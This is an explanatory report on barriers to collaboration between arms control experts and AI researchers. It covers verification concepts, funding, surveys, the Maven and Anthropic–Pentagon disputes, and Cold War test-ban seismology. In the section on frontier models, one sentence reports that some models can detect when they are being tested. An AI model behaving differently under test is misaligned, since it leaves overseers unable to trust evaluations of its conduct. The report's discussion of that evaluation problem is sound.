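# Collaboration between arms control experts and AI researchers: barriers, joint work and proposed remedies

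## What arms control experts and AI researchers do

In arms control, states agree to limit how they develop, test, hold or use weapons. Their agreements include formal treaties and looser arrangements, such as a promise to announce missile launches in advance. Nonproliferation, a related effort, aims to stop weapons, or the materials and knowledge to make them, from spreading to more states or groups. AI research here means building and studying machine learning systems, which are programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The two fields grew up separately, and their members have done little work together. Their subjects now overlap because armed forces are adopting AI systems and because governments and companies have begun to discuss limits on the most capable ones.

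### Arms control experts and their tools

An arms control expert may be a diplomat, a treaty lawyer, a weapons scientist or a policy analyst, and often holds several of these jobs over a career. For *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) interviewed four such experts. Rose Gottemoeller led the US team that negotiated New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and now does research at Stanford. Austin Long and Jane Vaynman moved to university posts from the Pentagon and the State Department. Michael Elliott represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the New START talks. Their colleagues trained in political science, law, physics or the armed forces, and learn much of the craft from one another. Elliott told CFR that experienced people used to teach the next generation, but that this handover has now broken down.

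Arms control experts work mostly with text and argument from day to day. New START's negotiators agreed on what an inspector could carry, down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". Arms control experts publish in international relations journals and in magazines such as *Foreign Affairs*, but much of what they write stays inside governments, where outsiders cannot read or check it.

Arms control experts' most familiar tool is the numerical limit, which requires a negotiated rule for what counts toward it. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would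 have found none to count.

Limits mean little to a rival who cannot check them. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, call verification the operational backbone of any arms control regime. Treaty verification involves gathering evidence and then making a political judgment about whether a party is keeping the agreement. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, seismologists at the time of the test-ban talks in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt that government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

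A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Examples include hotlines between capitals and advance notice of missile launches. The United States and Russia still give each other such notice, although New START has expired. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures as a tool for the meantime. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

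### Checks inside a state and checks between states

Nuclear verification takes two main forms. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) observes that AI writers who borrow from nuclear history often conflate the two.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog in Vienna, sends inspectors into states to check their declarations of civilian nuclear material. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb. *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) describes the routine at a power plant. The inspector compares the fuel that the plant has bought, stored and used, then spends hours in the reactor hall checking seals and cameras and looking into the spent fuel pond through a device that detects the blue glow of used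 fuel. At the time, the agency had about 385 inspectors, mostly physicists, chemists and engineers. It hired 15 to 25 a year from some 250 applicants and trained them for five or six months before their first supervised visits. No single instrument is enough to verify a declaration. An article from Georgia Tech explains that seals, cameras, samples and accounts together form a chain of knowledge over time, and that confidence is lost if the chain breaks.

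Nuclear inspections in Iran broke down after the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors back into those sites. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* that before the war Iran had built up 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the diversion of such material within one month, and it told Iran as early as July 2025 that a check was overdue (IAEA, 2025). In January 2026, it warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted, as it later reported to its member states (IAEA, 2026). The agency did not accuse Iran of diverting material, but it withheld its standard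 assurance to states in good standing that their material has "remained in peaceful activities".

A treaty between rivals works differently, because the parties inspect each other. Under New START, the two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads sat on each missile. American inspectors could arrive at a Russian base on short notice, choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The Russians could cover the casings to hide their design, as long as the number stayed visible. Russian inspectors had the same rights at American bases. Each side could make 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. Satellites supplied much of the remaining evidence, and both governments promised not to interfere with them. A joint commission handled disputes. The visits stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed.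 Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sums up verification between the superpowers as "trust but verify" and verification by international inspectors as "never trust, just verify." Panda and McKeon note that writers on AI usually apply the IAEA model to compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, inside a single country. A pact between Washington and Beijing would also need an agreed protocol, reciprocal rights, and two governments willing to be inspected, as New START had.

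### AI researchers and the models they build

AI researchers mostly come from computer science, mathematics and neighbouring subjects. They spend their days writing code, preparing data, starting training runs and interpreting the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The list gives a fair picture of who employs AI safety researchers: companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, universities from Berkeley to Tsinghua, government AI institutes, and nonprofit groups. Judging by the affiliations, one contributor came from an organisation that mediates armed conflicts and none came from a treaty inspectorate. This is less surprising given that the document covers only technical research, but it still shows how seldom the two professions meet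 in their ordinary work.

AI researchers publish quickly and, for the most part, openly. They post preprints, present at conferences such as the International Conference on Machine Learning, where Fujimoto and Benz's paper appeared, and write the reports that companies issue with new models. They take a result seriously when others can rerun the experiment or when it is reported as a score on a benchmark, a standardised test for models. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that developers game and exhaust benchmarks, and that good scores often fail to carry over to real tasks.

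A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. They gather and filter immense amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network's connection strengths, or "weights", whenever the network makes a mistake. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for desirable outputs, alternating between training and tests until it meets their specification. Then they add filters and tools, release the model through a website or as a download, and keep monitoring and updating it. Training, rather than a person, produces the rules by which the model works, and stores them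 in the weights in a form that people can only partly read. Developers therefore learn what a model does largely by testing it, and they cannot test everything that users will try. Some recent models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

This is unfamiliar to weapons inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can yet measure whether a neural network will do harm, and the methods for examining a network's inner workings have not produced evidence that AI experts generally accept.

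AI governance researchers work between the two professions. They study rules and institutions for AI, usually without building AI systems, and often write about the other two groups. Most of them work in universities and think tanks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), written at Stanford, reviews the record of verification under three types of nuclear agreement to judge how hard it would be to verify a treaty on AI. Less formal work appears on internet forums such as LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write. One post there, *If you can't trust then verify*, describes the American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. AI researchers probably learn much of their nuclear history second-hand from such writing. Arms control professionals engage with AI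 governance less often, but some do. The study by Wan and colleagues came out of a two-day event in April 2026 where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students examined arms control data for its relevance to AI governance.

### Shared words with different meanings

The term "verification" causes the most trouble. In a treaty, it concerns the conduct of a party who may be hiding something. In Casper and Mindermann's glossary, it means justifying the claim that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). The strictest version, formal verification, is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. An article in Lawfare draws on this tradition when it argues that all parties can inspect code down to the byte and prove it correct, while human inspectors come with no such guarantee. This is true of the code that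 parties can inspect, but an arms control expert would also ask about undeclared data centres. Among governance researchers, amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* uses "AI verification technologies" for tools that let countries coordinate over AI development, which returns the word to its treaty sense.

"Safeguards" means different things in the two fields. Nuclear safeguards detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons but cannot block it, and a state that expels the inspectors keeps its uranium. In AI companies, safeguards are measures to prevent misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) describes developers using several layers of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, in case one fails.

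In arms control, "control" means restraint that states accept by agreement, while AI researchers use the word for monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. "Stability" in arms control means that neither rival gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word to mean that a model keeps doing well what it already does well as developers update it.

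Arms control experts and AI researchers use "verification", "safeguards" and "stable" differently, so they can misread each other in a sentence such as "Verification is complete, the safeguards are in force, and the system is stable." In an AI company's release notes, this means that staff tested the model against its specification, that the filters are on, and that performance held steady through the last update. A diplomat could take it to mean that outside inspectors have checked the company's declarations and that rival states have no new cause for alarm, even though no outsider has inspected the company. In a diplomatic cable from Vienna, the same sentence means only that inspectors have counted the declared material, that they expect to notice if any goes missing, and that relations between the states concerned are calm. An engineer reading the cable would wrongly assume that some mechanism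 now prevents misuse and that someone has proved it works.

### Epistemic communities and the questions in common

Political scientists call a group of experts that speaks to governments with one voice an epistemic community. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, defined it as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and a common policy enterprise. Such communities gain influence when governments are uncertain, because leaders who do not understand a technical problem may not know what their own interests are. Haas added that the distribution of power still affects how far states follow expert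 advice.

Nuclear arms control is one of the cases in that special issue. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Haas's definition is wider and could include a community of diplomats, inspectors and machine learning engineers. Arms control experts and AI researchers do not yet form one. They may well both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they differ on the third item in Haas's list. A benchmark score, a proof and a negotiated judgement about acceptable doubt are different kinds of evidence, and neither profession has much practice weighing the other's.

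Arms control experts and AI researchers can practise working together on at least four problems. One is AI in weapons, especially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, though the exact definition is disputed. AI researchers know how a recognition system fails when conditions differ from its training data, and arms control experts know which definitions states will agree to and which they can check.

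AI could also be used in nuclear command, the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders order or withhold a launch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An AI system could make such a mistake more or less likely, depending on the model and on how much time and how many people there are between a warning and an order. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) saw significant room for policy to reduce the risks.

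AI may also help people make weapons. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse of their models. Testers can't find out how much a model helps unless they know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and much of that knowledge is secret for nuclear weapons.

The last problem is how to set agreed limits on AI itself. On 28 July 2026, according to amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Engineers can estimate how much computing power a rival could hide from a given set of checks. Someone must then decide how much hidden computing power an agreement can tolerate, which is the same sort of decision as choosing between three inspections and seven.

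## Funding, careers and attitudes to military work

A nuclear specialist who wants to spend a year learning how AI models behave needs a grant or a supportive employer, and so does an AI researcher who wants to spend a year on treaty inspections. Money may not be enough, because some AI researchers refuse military work and many arms control experts have spent their careers in or near defence ministries.

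### Private money for nuclear policy

Outside government, nuclear policy research depends on a handful of foundations. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put their giving at about $47 million a year, based on a database run by the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donor association where Toma has worked. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its total at roughly $100 million for 2015 to 2020, or nearly $17 million a year, which is close to Toma's $15 million.

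Governments and AI companies spend far more than the foundations. Toma compared the foundations' grants with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends on nuclear weapons. Developing a single leading AI system costs several times what all the foundations together gave the nuclear field in a year. That comparison gives some idea of what AI companies can afford to pay people, but not of the budgets for AI safety and AI governance research, which donors also partly fund.

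The MacArthur Foundation, which had supported nuclear work since the 1980s, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final $30 million in grants over three years. A review had credited its grantees with keeping diplomatic channels open and with small reductions in the world's stocks of nuclear material. But the foundation's goals were a stabilised nuclear regime by 2025 or a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030, and the review found no "line-of-sight" to either.

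Toma calculated that the field would be about $5 million a year short, roughly a tenth of its total funding, once MacArthur's last grants ended in 2023. This allowed for the $10 million or so a year that Longview Philanthropy, a newer donor, expected to give. Toma still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", because MacArthur had given large, multi-year grants with few conditions, some of them to organisations with few other major donors. Grantees told a reporter for Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that nuclear security faced the most acute problems of the fields the foundation was leaving. The grantees had an obvious interest in saying so, and Toma, who made the prediction before the money ran out, was arguing for more donations.

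The kind of funding probably matters more than the amount for collaboration with AI researchers. Toma argues that organisations without large, flexible grants struggle to take risks or attract talent. An institute that relies on a series of small project grants cannot easily let its missile specialist study machine learning for a year.

However, a poorly funded field tends to follow its donors' interests, and some of the newer donors care about AI. Longview also funds AI safety. Toma, drawing on Carl Robichaud, who co-leads Longview's nuclear programme, warns that a nuclear war could drive governments to rely on AI in dangerous ways. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported a 2026 survey of American national security practitioners. The shortage of money may therefore be pushing some nuclear experts towards AI, which weakens it as an explanation for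 the distance between the two groups.

### Jobs and nuclear diplomacy

AI companies have begun to hire people to think about what their most powerful models mean for security. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that few candidates are qualified and employers compete hard for them. All three work at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, which brought together more than 100 people from both fields in April 2026. They therefore see this market up close, but they give no figures to support the point. If they are right, each hire helps one company and takes a specialist away from the institutes and ministries that would otherwise deal with it.

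The government has the opposite shortage. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report the survey that the Future of Life Institute supported. They invited 350 American national security practitioners, found through professional networks and personal recommendations, and 111 replied between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government, typically for about ten years, and some had worked on arms control. In written answers, many complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government can't check what AI companies tell it about their products. The researchers acknowledge that people who already worry about AI were probably more likely to reply. That bias matters less for these complaints, because the respondents were describing offices they had worked in.

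Arms control experts also have fewer chances to practise than they once did. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Toma had predicted in 2022, and Americans who joined the field after the treaty's inspections stopped have never counted warheads at a Russian base under it. This fits Elliott's complaint to CFR that experienced people no longer train their successors. The treaty's end may also have freed some experts to take up new subjects. Jane Vaynman, whom CFR also interviewed, and Tristan Volpe have studied why states find restraint harder when they cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and Shaw and colleagues apply that argument to AI.

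Diplomats who raised AI in the main nuclear forum achieved little. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The 2026 conference ended without a final document, and Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators had by then removed every mention of AI from the draft. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) also concluded that the conference had failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

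The loss of the passage on AI is weak evidence that arms control experts don't care about the subject, because someone had drafted it and a few determined delegations can get a passage removed under a consensus rule. It is better evidence of a career problem, since a diplomat who had spent two years learning about AI for this conference would have had no agreed text to point to afterwards. AI diplomacy has moved faster at the AI safety summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and at a separate series of summits on military AI in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. Shaw and colleagues find these meetings so broad that nuclear and biological arms control can be overlooked. Arms control experts who want to work on AI therefore have few established places to do it as part of their jobs.

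### Surveys of AI researchers

Two surveys that predate current AI models still shape what people believe about AI researchers and the military. In one, published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported the views of 524 researchers they had questioned in 2019, all of whom had presented work at one of two leading machine learning conferences. The respondents put a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations and little in national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics.

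The second survey, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), focused on the Pentagon. Both halves of the title quote respondents. The researchers, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and 160 (4 percent) replied. The respondents resembled the wider group in employer size and location, but it is unknown whether they held similar opinions.

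About 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. CSET later pointed out that only 7 percent felt extremely negative. Those who objected worried most about how the Pentagon would use their work.

The survey included an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five invented Pentagon contracts and said whether they would work on it. Two contracts involved predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, two involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers in battle, and one involved back-office administration. Of the 21 people who read about American disaster relief, 18 (86 percent) were willing, compared with 8 of the 19 (42 percent) who read about headsets for American troops. These groups are tiny, but the difference between relief and battlefield projects was statistically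 significant. Whether the project was purely American or involved allies made no significant difference. The Pentagon was the customer for every contract, so the difference in willingness came from the purpose of the work.

Career worries came mostly from respondents who were already willing to do Pentagon work. Those who felt positive about it often named security clearances and thinly funded projects as drawbacks, but only one of the 17 who felt negative did. Some respondents objected that they might not be able to publish their results, which matters to researchers whose reputations depend on publishing. But when Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing, fewer chose looser publication rules than chose a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, or funding restricted to basic research. Publication rules seem to be more a nuisance to this group than a reason to stay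 away. The survey covered only industry, and university researchers might answer differently because their promotion depends more on papers.

CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compared the survey with a second one, also concluded that most technology professionals in both were comfortable working on Pentagon projects, depending on the use. Just over half of Aiken and colleagues' respondents had worked for an organisation with Pentagon contracts, so many American AI researchers already had some contact with the defence establishment through contracts and grants.

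A newer and much larger survey found less enthusiasm for military AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint site between 2020 and early 2024. They analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024, about 4 percent of those invited. Of the respondents who named a country, a quarter worked in the United States, 11 percent in Britain and 8 percent in China. Asked how governments should change their funding for different kinds of AI, respondents clearly favoured health and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. This result doesn't contradict the 2020 survey, because someone could want more public money spent on health and still accept a defence contract.

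The answers to an open question in the same survey may matter more for arms control. The researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 replies by subject. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent, and one respondent listed "armed forces" among the bad actors. Existential risk made up 3.4 percent of replies, and international competition and conflict 0.2 percent, or about seven people. Respondents could name only one main worry, so many more may also have worried about arms races. Still, almost nobody put the problem that arms control experts work on first, even though AI was already a regular subject of talks between governments. Such indifference would keep AI researchers and arms control experts apart even if the researchers had no objection to military work.

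### Google and Project Maven

The belief that AI researchers won't work with the military comes largely from one dispute. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and would not support AI for "weaponized systems".

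Senior defence officials attacked Google for refusing to help its own country while continuing to work in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The quarrel set back the Pentagon's plans for military AI.

The Maven protest shows that a determined group of employees can change a company's policy. It is much weaker evidence of what most AI researchers think, because people who don't mind military work had no reason to write a letter. The same year, some Microsoft employees asked their company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft went ahead with the bid and won the contract in October 2019. Google dropped its own pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025.

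### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over limits on military use that were set this time by the company's management. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline in late February to allow broader military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic still refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. By early March the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a supplier the government treats as a danger to its own security.

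Anthropic was already a military contractor, so the dispute was about particular uses rather than military work in general. Respondents in the 2020 experiment drew a similar distinction. In January, the Pentagon had written in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

Some employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reported that 691 people at Google and 96 at OpenAI had signed an appeal urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. That is enough signatures to concern managers, but the Google signers are a small share of the company's workforce. As with Maven, the signers also chose to take part, so they may not represent their colleagues' views.

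Not all security professionals supported the Pentagon. A bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the designation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The organisation had a stake in the matter because its vice president of policy was one of the signers. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, sympathised with Anthropic's position and argued that no current large language model belongs in a fully lethal autonomous weapon. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills to write similar limits into law.

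The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for which Shanahan co-wrote the foreword, opened a few weeks after the designation. Among its respondents, 56 percent supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation and 52 percent a ban on AI in mass surveillance. These are the two limits at issue in Anthropic's dispute, and they drew the least support of any in the survey. The most basic comparison is nuclear weapons, where 96 percent said that a human must make any decision to use them. Respondents gave their opinion of the limits, not of Anthropic's conduct, and an official could easily favour a ban on autonomous weapons but think it outrageous for a supplier to impose one by contract. Given how the researchers found their sample, the two narrow majorities could also shrink or disappear among security practitioners at large.

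Even so, the dispute is hard to describe as one between AI researchers and security professionals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents were at least as wary of AI companies as AI researchers are of the Pentagon. Several described officials who cannot tell marketing from technical fact and who risk letting companies write policy for their own profit. An arms control expert who shares that view might hesitate to work with an AI company, whatever its engineers think of the military.

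Both disputes were also about the terms on which a company sells software to its own government, rather than limits agreed between states. A clause in an American contract does not bind China or Russia. Arms control experts had relevant expertise, since governments have argued over autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years, but company executives and Pentagon officials did the negotiating.

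### Attitudes to arms control experts

AI researchers who distrust the Pentagon may also distrust the arms control experts who work for it or used to, but this has not been tested. The surveys covered attitudes to armed forces, governments and weapons projects, but not to people who negotiate treaties or inspect missile bases. Ties between arms control experts and the Pentagon are common, as the careers of CFR's interviewees show.

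The little indirect evidence available mostly counts against it. Aiken and colleagues asked 75 of their respondents whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. Respondents most trusted their own employers and universities, and they trusted intergovernmental organisations and the European Union more than American technology companies, the US government and the US military. Zhang and colleagues had found much the same in 2019. The International Atomic Energy Agency is an intergovernmental organisation, so its nuclear inspectors may well start with more goodwill than US military officers. However, researchers who trust such bodies to develop AI may not want to work with their inspectors.

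Objectors to Pentagon work mostly feared that it would cause harm, and around 40 percent of those asked would be more willing to join a project with defensive applications. Just under half saw the chance to influence the Pentagon as a benefit. Work on an arms control treaty ought to appeal to people with these views if they see it as a way to limit weapons, though some would not see it that way. One respondent rejected the Pentagon's whole purpose, saying it rested on the idea that nations are "separate, unequal", and might think no better of a treaty that leaves each side with 1,550 warheads.

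Familiarity with the Pentagon may also affect attitudes. Respondents who knew more about it, or had worked on its projects, felt more positive about it. But people who already liked the Pentagon were presumably more likely to take such work, so the survey cannot show that contact improves attitudes. If it does, the shortage of places where AI researchers and arms control experts meet would help distrust persist.

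A small extension of the 2020 experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could offer AI professionals a sixth contract, to build software that helps inspectors check compliance with a weapons treaty, and tell half of them that the Pentagon is paying and the other half that the International Atomic Energy Agency is. If willingness is high in both groups, the presumed distrust mostly doesn't exist. If it drops only when the Pentagon pays, arms control experts could avoid much of the problem by changing the sponsor.

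## Physicists and computer scientists in Cold War arms control

Seismologists built tools for checking whether states comply with nuclear test treaties, which is roughly what that experiment would ask of AI professionals. They and their physicist colleagues worked on test bans and missile limits for about forty years. Computer scientists joined the debate later, mostly over one American missile defence programme, and had far less effect on arms control. Both groups knew their subjects well, so knowledge alone does not explain the difference.

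### The Pugwash Conferences

Twenty-two scientists and scholars from ten countries met in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the summer home of Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who paid for the meeting. Most were physicists. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, organised it in response to a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had issued two years earlier. The Hungarian-American physicist Leo Szilard and senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences attended. Participants spoke only for themselves, which made Pugwash an early example of track 2 dialogue (talks between countries without officials). The Soviet scientists, however, almost certainly needed Moscow's consent to attend. Some recent meetings between Western and Chinese AI scientists copy the format.

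Pugwash produced estimates and proposals but built no instruments. At the first meeting, participants estimated how many people would fall ill from nuclear test fallout, and later meetings discussed ways to check a test ban. In 1962, American and Soviet participants in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could record tremors inside a country without foreign staff. That December, Khrushchev included three such stations in his test-ban offer, along with three inspections, which Washington considered too few. The 1963 treaty included neither stations nor inspections because it did not ban underground tests.

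Pugwash may have mattered more for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. American physicists argued that such defences push a rival to build more missiles and might tempt their owner to strike first, since the defences would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation. From about 1964 they made this case to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. Soviet leaders were slow to accept it. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence was not.

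### Seismologists and the test bans

In 1958, government-appointed scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and designed a network to monitor a complete test ban, with ten ships and at least 160 posts on land. Within months, new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had assumed, and diplomats began to argue over inspections. In response, the Pentagon funded university seismology and a standard network of about 120 stations around the world through its Vela Uniform programme. Most of the work was unclassified, and it also helped scientists to study earthquakes. By the 1970s, many American seismologists had spent much of their careers working on how to detect underground tests, although no complete test ban had been agreed.

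Sweden proposed the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in 1976 under the disarmament conference in Geneva. Governments on both sides of the Cold War and several neutral ones sent seismologists to design a system for states to share seismic data. They were not to discuss whether a test ban was desirable. In a trial in 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as arrival times and amplitudes, over the telecommunications network that weather services use. In a second trial in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. A third began in 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and adopted much of the experts' design, including 170 seismic stations. Several states whose ratification the treaty requires, among them the United States and China, have not ratified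 it, so it has never entered into force, although the stations are operating.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, and Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, led the two sides. Seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had the first instruments running in Kazakhstan by July, and the project soon had three stations there, each within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site. The stations measured how quiet the ground was and how well it carried the high-frequency waves that help tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

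The stations showed that the Soviet government would let Americans operate scientific instruments close to a nuclear test site, which Soviet governments had resisted for decades. They did not monitor Soviet tests, because Gorbachev had already suspended testing when they opened, and after it resumed in February 1987 the instruments had to be off during each explosion. They also did not serve a treaty in force, since the NRDC wanted a complete test ban and the Reagan administration did not.

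The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was an official project concerning the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which forbade underground tests above 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified the treaty and accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. The accusation depended on how seismologists converted magnitude to yield. They use the formula m = a + b log Y, where m is the magnitude that distant stations record, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the geology. A common fit for the Nevada test site is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. For the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, it is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y. A 150-kiloton explosion therefore registers about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan, mainly because the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the wave. Putting the Kazakh reading into the Nevada formula gives more than 450 kilotons, three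 times the limit. American officials did correct for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small.

The experiment let each side measure one of the other's explosions at close range. Weapons scientists from both countries' laboratories took part, in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans favoured calculating the yield from how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened a cable in a hole near the bomb. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurement, and the two teams compared the results. In 1990 the governments agreed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had by then carried out its last test, so the new rules were little used.

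*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as an example of rivals' joint work on verification that helped arms control. The experiment did help, but both governments had decided to improve the treaty's verification before it began.

### Whether experts or governments led

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) is the best-known account of how much experts contributed to nuclear arms control. Emanuel Adler, a political scientist writing in the same special issue as Haas, argued that an American epistemic community created the shared understanding on which the superpowers later based their negotiations. No leader had experienced a nuclear war between two armed powers, so leaders' expectations came from theories and models made by a small group of experts.

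In Adler's account, strategists such as the economist Thomas Schelling and scientists such as the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner developed the idea in the late 1950s that enemies could cooperate to make deterrence more stable without disarming. The Kennedy administration then brought some of them into government, including Wiesner as the president's science adviser, and adopted parts of their programme. The idea reached Moscow through Pugwash, other private contacts and the negotiations themselves. Finally, it became routine as agencies and treaties came to depend on it. Adler's main example is the ABM Treaty, which only makes sense if one accepts that a defence can be dangerous.

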